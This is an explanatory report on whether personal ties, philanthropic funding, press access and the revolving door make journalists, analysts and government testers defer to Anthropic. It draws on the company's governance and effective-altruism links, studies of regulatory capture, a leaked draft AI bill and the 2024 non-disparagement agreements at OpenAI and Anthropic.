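# Do social ties, press access and job moves make outsiders defer to safety-focused AI labs?

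## The labs, funders and institutes involved, and how they are connected

A few AI developers present safety as their founding purpose. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the main one today, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented itself similarly in its early years. Companies like these make claims that most people cannot check, such as that a new model is safe enough to release, so the public relies on outsiders to check them, chiefly reporters, policy analysts and government testers. Many of those outsiders have some connection with the companies. They may move in the same social circle, take grants from a company's investors, need its executives to return their calls, or hope to work there. Critics argue that these ties lead outsiders to defer to safety-focused labs, which means going easier on them than on their competitors. Others answer that the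 field is small and that people who worry about AI would know one another anyway.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president, are siblings. They left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the group left partly out of concern that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety research.

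Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, exists to hold the company to this purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake and elect four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of that vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares carry no general vote. A charity or foundation with a small holding therefore has a financial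 interest in Anthropic but almost no say in how it is run.

The size of that interest changed in November 2026, when Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares in a record IPO (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026) at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares were priced at $83, began trading on 19 November and closed at $88.91 on the second day.

### The ties to effective altruism

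Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its main organisations, says it encourages people "to combine compassion and care with evidence and reason" (quoted in Shultz (2026), *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, which attacks the movement). Its followers give to charities that they believe achieve the most per dollar, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Many of them also concluded, years before ChatGPT, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. The movement became a large source of money and staff for AI safety work, and some of the people it drew in later founded or joined Anthropic.

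Anthropic's early links to effective altruism (EA) are personal and well documented. Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, was the 67th. Askell was once married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Co-founder Jack Clark has also signed, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a blog post in 2019 explaining the decision to identify as an effective altruist.

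Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, while Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and then Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker in the EA world. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario Amodei while they were engaged, and later married.

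Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, but the company did not announce it. Mathews and Goldman reported the move a month later, after Karnofsky had updated a LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson then confirmed it. Karnofsky had the junior-sounding title "member of technical staff" but was hired to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of powerful models, and by February 2026 had led the writing of a new version. Karnofsky, a founder of the biggest funder of AI safety work and a member of OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, now drafts the commitments that outsiders use to judge Anthropic. Karnofsky has disclosed a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through marriage.

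Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had similar ties. In March 2025 they were Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (EA); Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long supported. Robinson's link is stronger than Bahl's, because Robinson led a central EA body, while Bahl's organisation received money on GiveWell's advice, which is little evidence of Bahl's own views. Sitting trustees choose new ones, so they could have kept recruiting from the same circle, but they went outside it for Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who had joined by July 2026. Anthropic explained the choice by citing Bernanke's experience of economies under sudden strain. One of the five seats was vacant at the time of the share listing.

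Anthropic's leaders have played down the company's ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in early 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the label. "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term," she said. Askell told *Wired* that some effective altruists worked at the company but that the movement was not a theme there.

In March 2025 an effective altruist listed the pledges, the shared house, the trustees and the early investors, and called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic's ties to EA were weak. The critic said it would have been enough for Anthropic to acknowledge that EA principles motivate many people at the company, without adopting the EA label. The critic worried more that if executives were evasive about facts anyone could look up, they might not be candid when more was at stake. An Anthropic employee in the discussion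 agreed that the quotations were misleading, and judged the company far closer to EA than almost any other large firm, but far less close than an actual EA organisation. The employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

The objection was factually correct. Apart from the founders' history, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Transformer found that this was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. But the employee's last point is equally important. Although a shared movement is evidence of contact, some of the people in contact with Anthropic are its harshest critics.

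### The funders and their shares

Three funders come up again and again in arguments about Anthropic's influence. All have a link to its stock, though of different kinds.

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded as Open Philanthropy, took its present name in November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion to various causes, mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, and they work closely with Coefficient on their giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient is so dominant in AI safety funding that it has publicly asked other donors to help correct its blind spots. Its grants reach researchers, journalists and fellows who work in Congress.

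The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a smaller grant programme focused mainly on risks to humanity's long-term survival. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, comes from outside the EA world. It is interested in how technology affects society at large. Because it is a company rather than a conventional foundation, it can buy shares in start-ups as well as make grants.

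In 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised its first $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz also investing. Neither investment came from a grant programme, and Anthropic did not name the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy among the investors. Tallinn has described a policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. There is not enough public information to estimate how much of his holding remains or what it is worth now.

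Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic and served as a board observer, who attends meetings without a vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. The New York Times reported this on the day of the listing, in an article that Jacobine (2026) reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The newspaper valued the stake only at "billions of dollars", and the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so the article does not establish that Coefficient Giving owns Anthropic stock. The transfer did not necessarily remove the conflict of interest, because a higher share price still means more money for whatever the nonprofit supports, and outsiders cannot see what that is.

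FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was a third large EA donor and once held a bigger stake in Anthropic than either of the other two. It invested $500 million before collapsing in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for $884 million and used the money to repay customers.

Omidyar Network became a shareholder through that sale. In March 2024 it spent $1.5 million on Anthropic shares from the FTX estate, while the Ford Foundation spent $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares at about $30 each, including just under 50,000 for Omidyar. ImpactAlpha disclosed in the same article that Ford is one of its investors and that Omidyar Network has sponsored its projects.

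Explaining its purchase of Anthropic shares, Omidyar Network (2024) praised the company as "recognized for its commitment to transparency, accountability, and safety" and hoped that sympathetic shareholders would help protect its mission after what it called the governance failures at OpenAI. Omidyar Network's *Who We Are* still presents the purchase as an example of its strategy and says that it led the group of philanthropies. This investor's endorsement of one lab, and its unfavourable comparison with a rival, should be noted wherever Omidyar also provides funding.

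The current value of Omidyar's shares is uncertain. Multiplying 50,000 shares by the price of $88.91 gives about $4.4 million, which is almost certainly far too low because Anthropic must have split its shares since March 2024, turning each old share into several new ones. At $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. If there had been that many in March 2024, the price of $30 would have valued the company at more than $500 billion, but investors valued it at only $60 billion in January 2025. A figure of more than $55 million has circulated since the listing. 凤凰网's *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者* (2026), a Chinese news report, takes it from the website ZeroHedge and cites no filing for it. The order of magnitude is plausible, given that the company's valuation rose 25-fold after January 2025, but the figure is not established.

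These holdings may matter less in future than the wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. But Anthropic described the founders' pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

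Still, charities are already preparing for it, and Coefficient Giving, which Semafor calls a favourite of Anthropic executives, expects to advise many of the new donors. TNW inferred that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices, which holds only if the donors choose to fund scrutiny. But Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has raised much the same possibility, writing that its employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

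### The government testing institutes

Two public bodies test the most advanced AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. It also began as an AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025.

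Their technical staff test whether a model can do things that might be dangerous, such as helping someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold up against a determined user. They often do this before the public can use the model. Neither institute has a regulator's usual power to grant or withdraw licences, and their early access has rested largely on agreements with the companies. The American institute signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The institutes therefore need the goodwill of the companies whose models they test. Both also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the labs.

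### What counts as deference

Deference here means checking a company's claims less, or judging its conduct more mildly, than one would if a rival said or did the same. Suppose two labs each promise to publish a safety report before releasing any new model, and each then releases a model without one. A reporter writes that the first lab broke its promise and that the second is still finalising its paperwork. If the facts don't explain the difference, the reporter has deferred to the second lab.

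Showing that a writer defers to Anthropic requires comparing their coverage of it with their coverage of a rival, since they may be gentle with everyone. A difference in tone still proves little if the cases differed, for example because one lab had announced a delay in advance and the other had hidden it. Deference is also hard to prove because some of it consists of questions that nobody asked, which leave no trace.

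It also makes it tempting to accept weaker evidence, especially evidence that someone believes AI is dangerous. That belief can lead a person to admire a company that talks about the danger, or to want the company stopped. Fear of AI has not made Holly Elmore or Moskovitz uncritical, for example. Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US and takes the danger as seriously as anyone, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz helped to finance Anthropic and now says that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down".

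Agreeing with a company about policy is also different from deferring to it. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. An analyst who supports the same candidates has reached the same conclusion as Anthropic on that question, perhaps for reasons that predate the company. The analyst would be deferring if they then took Anthropic's safety tests on trust while demanding proof from OpenAI.

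### Four channels of influence

Ties could produce deference in four main ways, and each leaves different evidence behind.

The first is community. People tend to believe those they know, respect or resemble, and they dislike falling out with friends. When this happens to officials, scholars of regulation call it cultural capture, a form of regulatory capture that works through shared identity, status and relationships, without bribes or threats. Regulatory capture is the process by which public rules or bodies come to serve the industry they are meant to oversee. An official captured through culture is sincere, so a search for corrupt motives will miss the problem. The same mechanism could affect a journalist or an analyst.

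Funding can lead to favourable treatment more directly, even if the funder never demands it. Recipients who hope for another grant can avoid what they guess would annoy the people who decide on it. A funder can also choose applicants who already agree with it, which is harder to test for because nobody's opinion has to change.

Access journalism is reporting that depends on interviews, visits or early information that the subject can grant or withhold, so reporters have a reason to keep the subject happy. Government testers are in a similar position when they need a company's model before its release.

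The last channel is job moves between government and the companies it regulates or buys from, known as the revolving door. Former officials bring contacts and inside knowledge to a new employer, and former lab employees may take old loyalties into government. The prospect of a job can also matter, since an official who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable to the company now.

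Real cases usually involve more than one kind of tie. Karnofsky was a friend and housemate of Anthropic's chief executive, helped found the field's main funder, married Anthropic's president and eventually joined the company. If someone with a grant from Coefficient Giving writes favorably about the Responsible Scaling Policy, the cause might be the grant, a friendship, the hope of a job or the merits of the policy, and readers can't tell which from the article alone.

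## The case that the ties produce deference

The critics' strongest argument starts from the fact that outsiders have to judge claims they cannot test. It does not depend on anyone giving an order or buying a favourable review.

### How deference could arise without instructions

Suppose a lab announces that its new model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. A reporter covering the announcement doesn't have the model, the test results or the people who ran the tests, all of which the lab has. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology law, lists this kind of information gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and gives AI as a prime example. Companies can also widen the gap by disclosing less. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked policy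 experts how the industry exerts influence, and one pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

So the reporter phones one of the few people who understand the subject, perhaps a researcher who tests models or an analyst at a think tank. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on regulating AI through private firms, observes that people qualified to work in an industry often have the skills and contacts for a job at its regulator, which can lead to "group-think about what the risks are". *Regulatory Markets* (2023) also lists overlapping professional networks among the subtler routes to regulatory capture. A reporter who calls three experts may believe their opinions are independent when all three learned the subject from the same people and meet at the same conferences.

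Many people in this pool also stand to gain if Anthropic does well. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who have funded much of the field's work, were early investors in the company, and its co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares. A safety researcher whose grant runs out in 2027 can see that the next one might come from these investors or co-founders, and Anthropic is also a likely employer.

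Suppose this researcher finds a flaw in the lab's weapons test. She has a friend at the lab, so she emails the friend before posting anything. The friend says the next version will fix it, which is plausible, so she waits. Months later, she writes that the test "could be more rigorous". If the test had come from a lab where she knew nobody, she might have published the flaw the day she found it. She has been polite and careful, and nobody has asked her for anything, but the public has learned about the problem late and in softer language. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, makes the same point about capture in general, describing it as a process that "need not be a corrupt one".

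The researcher may not have had to soften her view. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can back people who already sincerely hold views that suit it, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Donors could do the same when they fund policy staff, such as the Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

Most of this argument would apply to any AI company. Secret test results and a shortage of experts could make outsiders lenient towards OpenAI and Google too, in which case a safety-focused lab would get no special deference. The friendships and the shares set Anthropic apart, and much of the money has not arrived yet. If the critics are right about money, experts who could benefit from the promised donations should become gentler towards Anthropic, compared with its rivals, as the money arrives. That would be a fairly good test, because the friendships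 are much older and so probably wouldn't explain a new change.

### Two groups of critics

Two groups that agree on little else accuse Anthropic of having captured the people who should be checking it.

Academics and watchdog organisations see ordinary corporate influence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, concludes from the agreements that the US AI Safety Institute signed with AI companies in August 2024 that the industry had persuaded the government to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". Yet much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have set documentation and review requirements for the largest AI companies. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but adds, "don't let's leave the solution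 to Anthropic and Open AI."

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety work could help a company avoid regulation. They open with Anthropic's response to SB 1047, in which Dario Amodei argued that the newness of the science of testing models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge class safety tests as mechanisms of change, their term for technical work that helps a company secure the rules it wants. A legislator who sees an impressive testing programme may decide to leave safety to voluntary standards, which the company largely controls.

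Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests are ineffective. So an independent expert could check a lab's tests thoroughly, praise them for good reasons and still help the lab escape a binding law, without deferring to anyone. Yew and Judge also quote OpenAI making a similar argument in 2023, so Anthropic is not the only lab to have used this tactic.

The other group is accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly with few restrictions, and their allies in the Trump administration. Its best-known member is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" in October 2025. That month, he wrote in reply to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible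 for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after leaving his post as AI czar, according to Fortune (2026). The following month he said that product liability should discipline AI companies, and he rejected a system of government approvals, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He also told an interviewer that concern about AI "is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

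The administration has been less consistent. When it renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Less than a year later, it asked the renamed body, CAISI, to review models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

The two groups disagree about what Anthropic has allegedly gained. The watchdogs think the industry's influence leaves the public with too little regulation, while Sacks thinks Anthropic's influence burdens start-ups with too much. Amodei's objection to prescriptive law fits the watchdogs' account better. But the accounts are partly compatible, because a company can want a law that demands only what the company already does. The former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing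 practices into regulation, which requires little of them and forces competitors to match them.

Noah and Sacks disagree on the remedy. Noah wants the government to regulate AI without letting the labs design the rules, while Sacks wants to leave safety mainly to developers and the courts.

Sacks's critics also question his motives, though a self-interested accuser may still be right. Gizmodo noted that he had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies and mocked him for worrying about everyone's regulatory capture except his own. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some capture accusations, particularly when companies make accusations that seem self-serving, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example.

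A bigger problem is that neither group is really describing deference. Sacks objects to what Anthropic asks lawmakers to do, but a lawmaker can examine the company's claims closely and still vote for a bill it likes. The watchdogs complain mostly about the whole industry. Their agreement that "capture" is happening therefore adds little support to the argument that friends, grants and jobs produce deference.

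### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers, but approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

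The most common answer was agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems or solutions and away from others. It came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, academic capture in 10 and the selective release of information in nine.

The study also comes closest to discussing a safety-focused lab in its treatment of agenda-setting. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a case of a company promoting its own rules, and report the experts' concern that such announcements set the agenda for regulation. They add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

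A less common answer, cultural capture through status, is more relevant to social ties. It came up in seven interviews. Wei and colleagues define it as officials being more likely to adopt a position when they think the person advancing it ranks above them socially, economically or intellectually. A policymaker might accept a witness's view because the witness is a technical expert, or might want to associate with the chief executive of a fashionable company and come to share that executive's opinions. One interviewee spoke of politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

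Media capture also came up in seven interviews. In media capture, an industry influences journalists or what they publish, and the coverage then influences officials, either directly or through public opinion. Examples included sponsored articles and events that companies co-host with news organisations. Some interviewees thought personal relationships and status could affect media staff as well, though others pointed out that news outlets can be "super anti-tech".

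These answers support parts of the argument for deference, but when the experts described technical status giving people influence, they mainly described executives who oppose regulation and who say that the engineers building AI are not afraid of it. Anthropic's executives say nearly the opposite. Prestige could influence outsiders just as much in their case, but the interviews do not document this, and it can only be inferred from how prestige worked for the other executives.

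The interviews gave even less support to shared identity. Critics of Anthropic rely heavily on the idea that the people who judge it belong to the same movement, but none of the interviewees suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry in the way scholars say financial regulators identified with finance. Personal acquaintance had more support. One economist said that an executive at a major AI company had more of a voice in policy debates partly because of the executive's many relationships.

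The interviews also offered little support for Sacks. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One reasoned that AI developers had not yet built a successful business, which is out of date now that investors have valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The other said training a model already cost so much that regulation would hardly add to the barrier to entry, which is still a reasonable argument about the largest models.

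Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" only for a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had reached that point. The study records perceptions, so a score of seven means that experts in seven interviews considered a mechanism important. It does not measure how often the mechanism operates or how much effect it has. The sample was not random, and the interviews took place before the US institute had signed a testing agreement with any lab.

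### Counting capture in news stories

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies capture regulation, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences, and tried to count them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five were Reuters stories from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had been sharing in a private forum.

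They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what the researchers call "elusion of law", in which companies ignore existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpret them in contentious ways. They also recorded the reasons people gave for resisting regulation. The most common was "Regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, which appeared in 15. Sacks's remark about damage to start-ups would easily fit the first of these, so his accusation of capture would count on the researchers' list as a standard excuse for capture.

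The study does not focus on social ties to safety-focused labs. Its closest category is "ethics washing", in which companies pose as guardians of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action, but this category doesn't cover whether outsiders believed them. The revolving door accounted for only 10 of the 249 instances. Birhane and colleagues also cite earlier research on AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which is more useful for the argument about deference. It found that representatives of technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society groups 6%. Reporters seem to rely on insiders, though these figures concern the industry in general.

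The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the forum but in two of the 75 Reuters stories. Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two people read each one separately, and they initially marked the same patterns in 21 of the 100 and had no pattern in common in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped cases where they could not agree, so the final list is more careful but still a matter of judgement.

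A count of news stories also measures what reporters noticed and editors published. If journalists were lenient toward a company, it would appear in fewer of these stories, and the method would make it look better than it was. The study cannot show that any of the patterns changed a law. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not establish causes, and one of the researchers repeated this in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

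The study also cannot show whether Anthropic appears more or less often than its rivals. The researchers narrowed thousands of search results by keeping only headlines that contained certain words. The list included "OpenAI", "Google", "Meta", "Microsoft" and "DeepSeek" but not "Anthropic", so a story about Anthropic could get through only if its headline contained another listed word, such as "policy" or "CEO".

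The lead researcher's group itself receives grants from the AI Collaborative of the Omidyar Group, which belongs to the same family of organisations as Omidyar Network, an Anthropic shareholder. Birhane and colleagues still list Anthropic among the companies whose influence they say governments should treat as an emergency.

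## The case that the ties reflect expertise and shared concern

People who defend the field's ties would find it normal that Birhane and colleagues criticised Anthropic despite their funding. These defenders think that testers, analysts and reporters know people at Anthropic because so few people understand the most advanced models, and that they share the company's fears because they had those fears first.

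### Which came first, the opinion or the tie

Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes people who know how to train models and get past their safeguards, and many of these people learned this at the labs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an AI safety forum, lists former OpenAI staff who went on to UK AISI, Horizon and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An institute that refused to hire such people would depend on the labs to explain their own test results, and this dependence is one of the conditions for capture.

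Former lab staff can still be bound by contracts with their old employer, though. According to the same post, OpenAI had until recently prevented hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it. A tester under such a contract might be more careful about criticising OpenAI than Anthropic because of the contract, not because of friendship.

The defenders' main argument is self-selection. Imagine an analyst who read about the dangers of AI as a student in 2014, took a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and now shares a flat with an Anthropic engineer. She and her flatmate both want the law to require safety tests, but she wanted this before she had the grant or the flatmate. If most people in the field have a history like hers, a survey would show that those with ties to Anthropic agree with it more than other people do, even if no tie had ever changed anyone's mind, because their early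 fear of AI would have led them to both the opinion and the friends.

Self-selection explains well why people agree that AI is dangerous, but it explains less well why they might trust Anthropic, which did not exist in 2014. The analyst formed any opinion of the company later, when she already had her grant and probably some of her friends. A self-selected group of sincere people can also be lopsided, so the public may still hear mostly one view.

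Trust could also come from the company's conduct. The Information reported that OpenAI had updated its policy on whistleblower complaints after Anthropic took similar steps. A reporter can credit Anthropic with going first without deferring to it, because that was the order of events. But The Information also reported in the same article that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets. Mentioning the policy without the lobbying would be harder to defend.

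### Criticism from inside the community

In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and AI safety advocates were among the first to attack it. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. One advocate was "viscerally angry", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that overrode some state laws. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, long seen as the company promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

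Some of the harshest reviews of Anthropic's draft bill came from writers with close links to the movement. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The draft seemed to Hashim to put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

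Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language. He said Anthropic had shared it with only a few congressional offices and that it did not include everything the company wanted. This did not convince Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and has helped choose grantees for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mostly pays for. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so the draft revealed what Anthropic would settle for.

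Anthropic had always said it would push for tough regulation even when that hurt its interests, and Hashim judged the bill against that promise. Someone who saw Anthropic as an ordinary technology company would hardly have been surprised that it wanted a lenient law, but its community expects more of it and so has more to be angry about. The effective altruist who accused Anthropic in March 2025 of dishonesty about its links to the movement had a similar complaint.

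People close to Anthropic may also hear about more of its failings. AI Lab Watch's *New page* announced a list of integrity incidents at the leading labs. A reader who remarked on how short the Google DeepMind section was was told not to read too much into it, partly because the compiler lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and moved in circles especially aware of Anthropic. Here, social ties made the record of Anthropic's misconduct longer than it would otherwise have been.

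The response to the leaked bill is good evidence against a general habit of deference, but it was an easy test because anyone could read the draft and compare it with the FRONTIER Act. The critics' argument was about claims that outsiders cannot check, such as the result of a weapons test, and a person who attacked a bad bill in public could still accept a friend's word on those.

### Two sets of exit agreements

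In 2024, the public learned within a few weeks that both OpenAI and Anthropic had asked departing employees to sign secret promises not to criticise their employer. Two labs rarely do such similar things at almost the same time, so the episode allows a more direct comparison than usual.

Kelsey Piper broke the OpenAI story on 17 May for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, had left without signing and said he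 had to give up a huge sum.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day and said he had not known about the provision. Company documents leaked to Vox then showed that he and other executives had signed papers giving OpenAI power over former employees' equity, Gizmodo reported. The company had given at least two departing employees only seven days to sign. On 23 May, it told former staff that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

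About six weeks after Piper's story, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money in exchange for a promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He cited private information that he could not share. He added that he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the same forum. He said the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. It had, however, routinely included them in severance agreements, which offer departing employees extra pay, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it, and that the company would not enforce the promise against people who raised safety concerns.

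Other forum users kept pressing McCandlish. He had said he regretted that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that their own agreement explicitly barred them from mentioning it. Someone else asked why Anthropic had said nothing when the OpenAI story broke. Another user listed promises the company had yet to keep or clarify, including a programme to pay people who found flaws in its models.

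They also wanted to know how Anthropic's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy worked. An employee said that reports went to McCandlish, and that anyone who didn't trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei was the person responsible. A user pointed out that this was awkward for a complaint about the chief executive, her brother. The employee agreed and offered to suggest another route.

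So the people with the closest ties to Anthropic exposed the agreements and questioned its explanation, but few journalists followed up. Bloomberg and Gizmodo covered the OpenAI story within a week, and in June Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* credited Vox's reporting when it discussed a new group of OpenAI critics. The OpenAI story was still in the news the following April. Habryka's disclosure about Anthropic was discussed mostly in forums and newsletters, and there is little sign that a major news outlet reported it at the time.

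Some of this difference is easy to justify. OpenAI threatened to take away something people had already earned, while an Anthropic employee who refused to sign lost only the extra pay on offer. A start-up founder in the forum discussion noted that standard severance letters include promises of confidentiality and not to criticise. Piper had also seen the OpenAI agreement, whereas Habryka had information he couldn't share.

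The OpenAI story was also more newsworthy. It came out days after the company's chief scientist had resigned, and in it the company's famous chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to contradict himself. A lawsuit then helped keep the story in the news. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who was by then working at Anthropic, had accused Altman in a court filing of lying to employees about what he knew.

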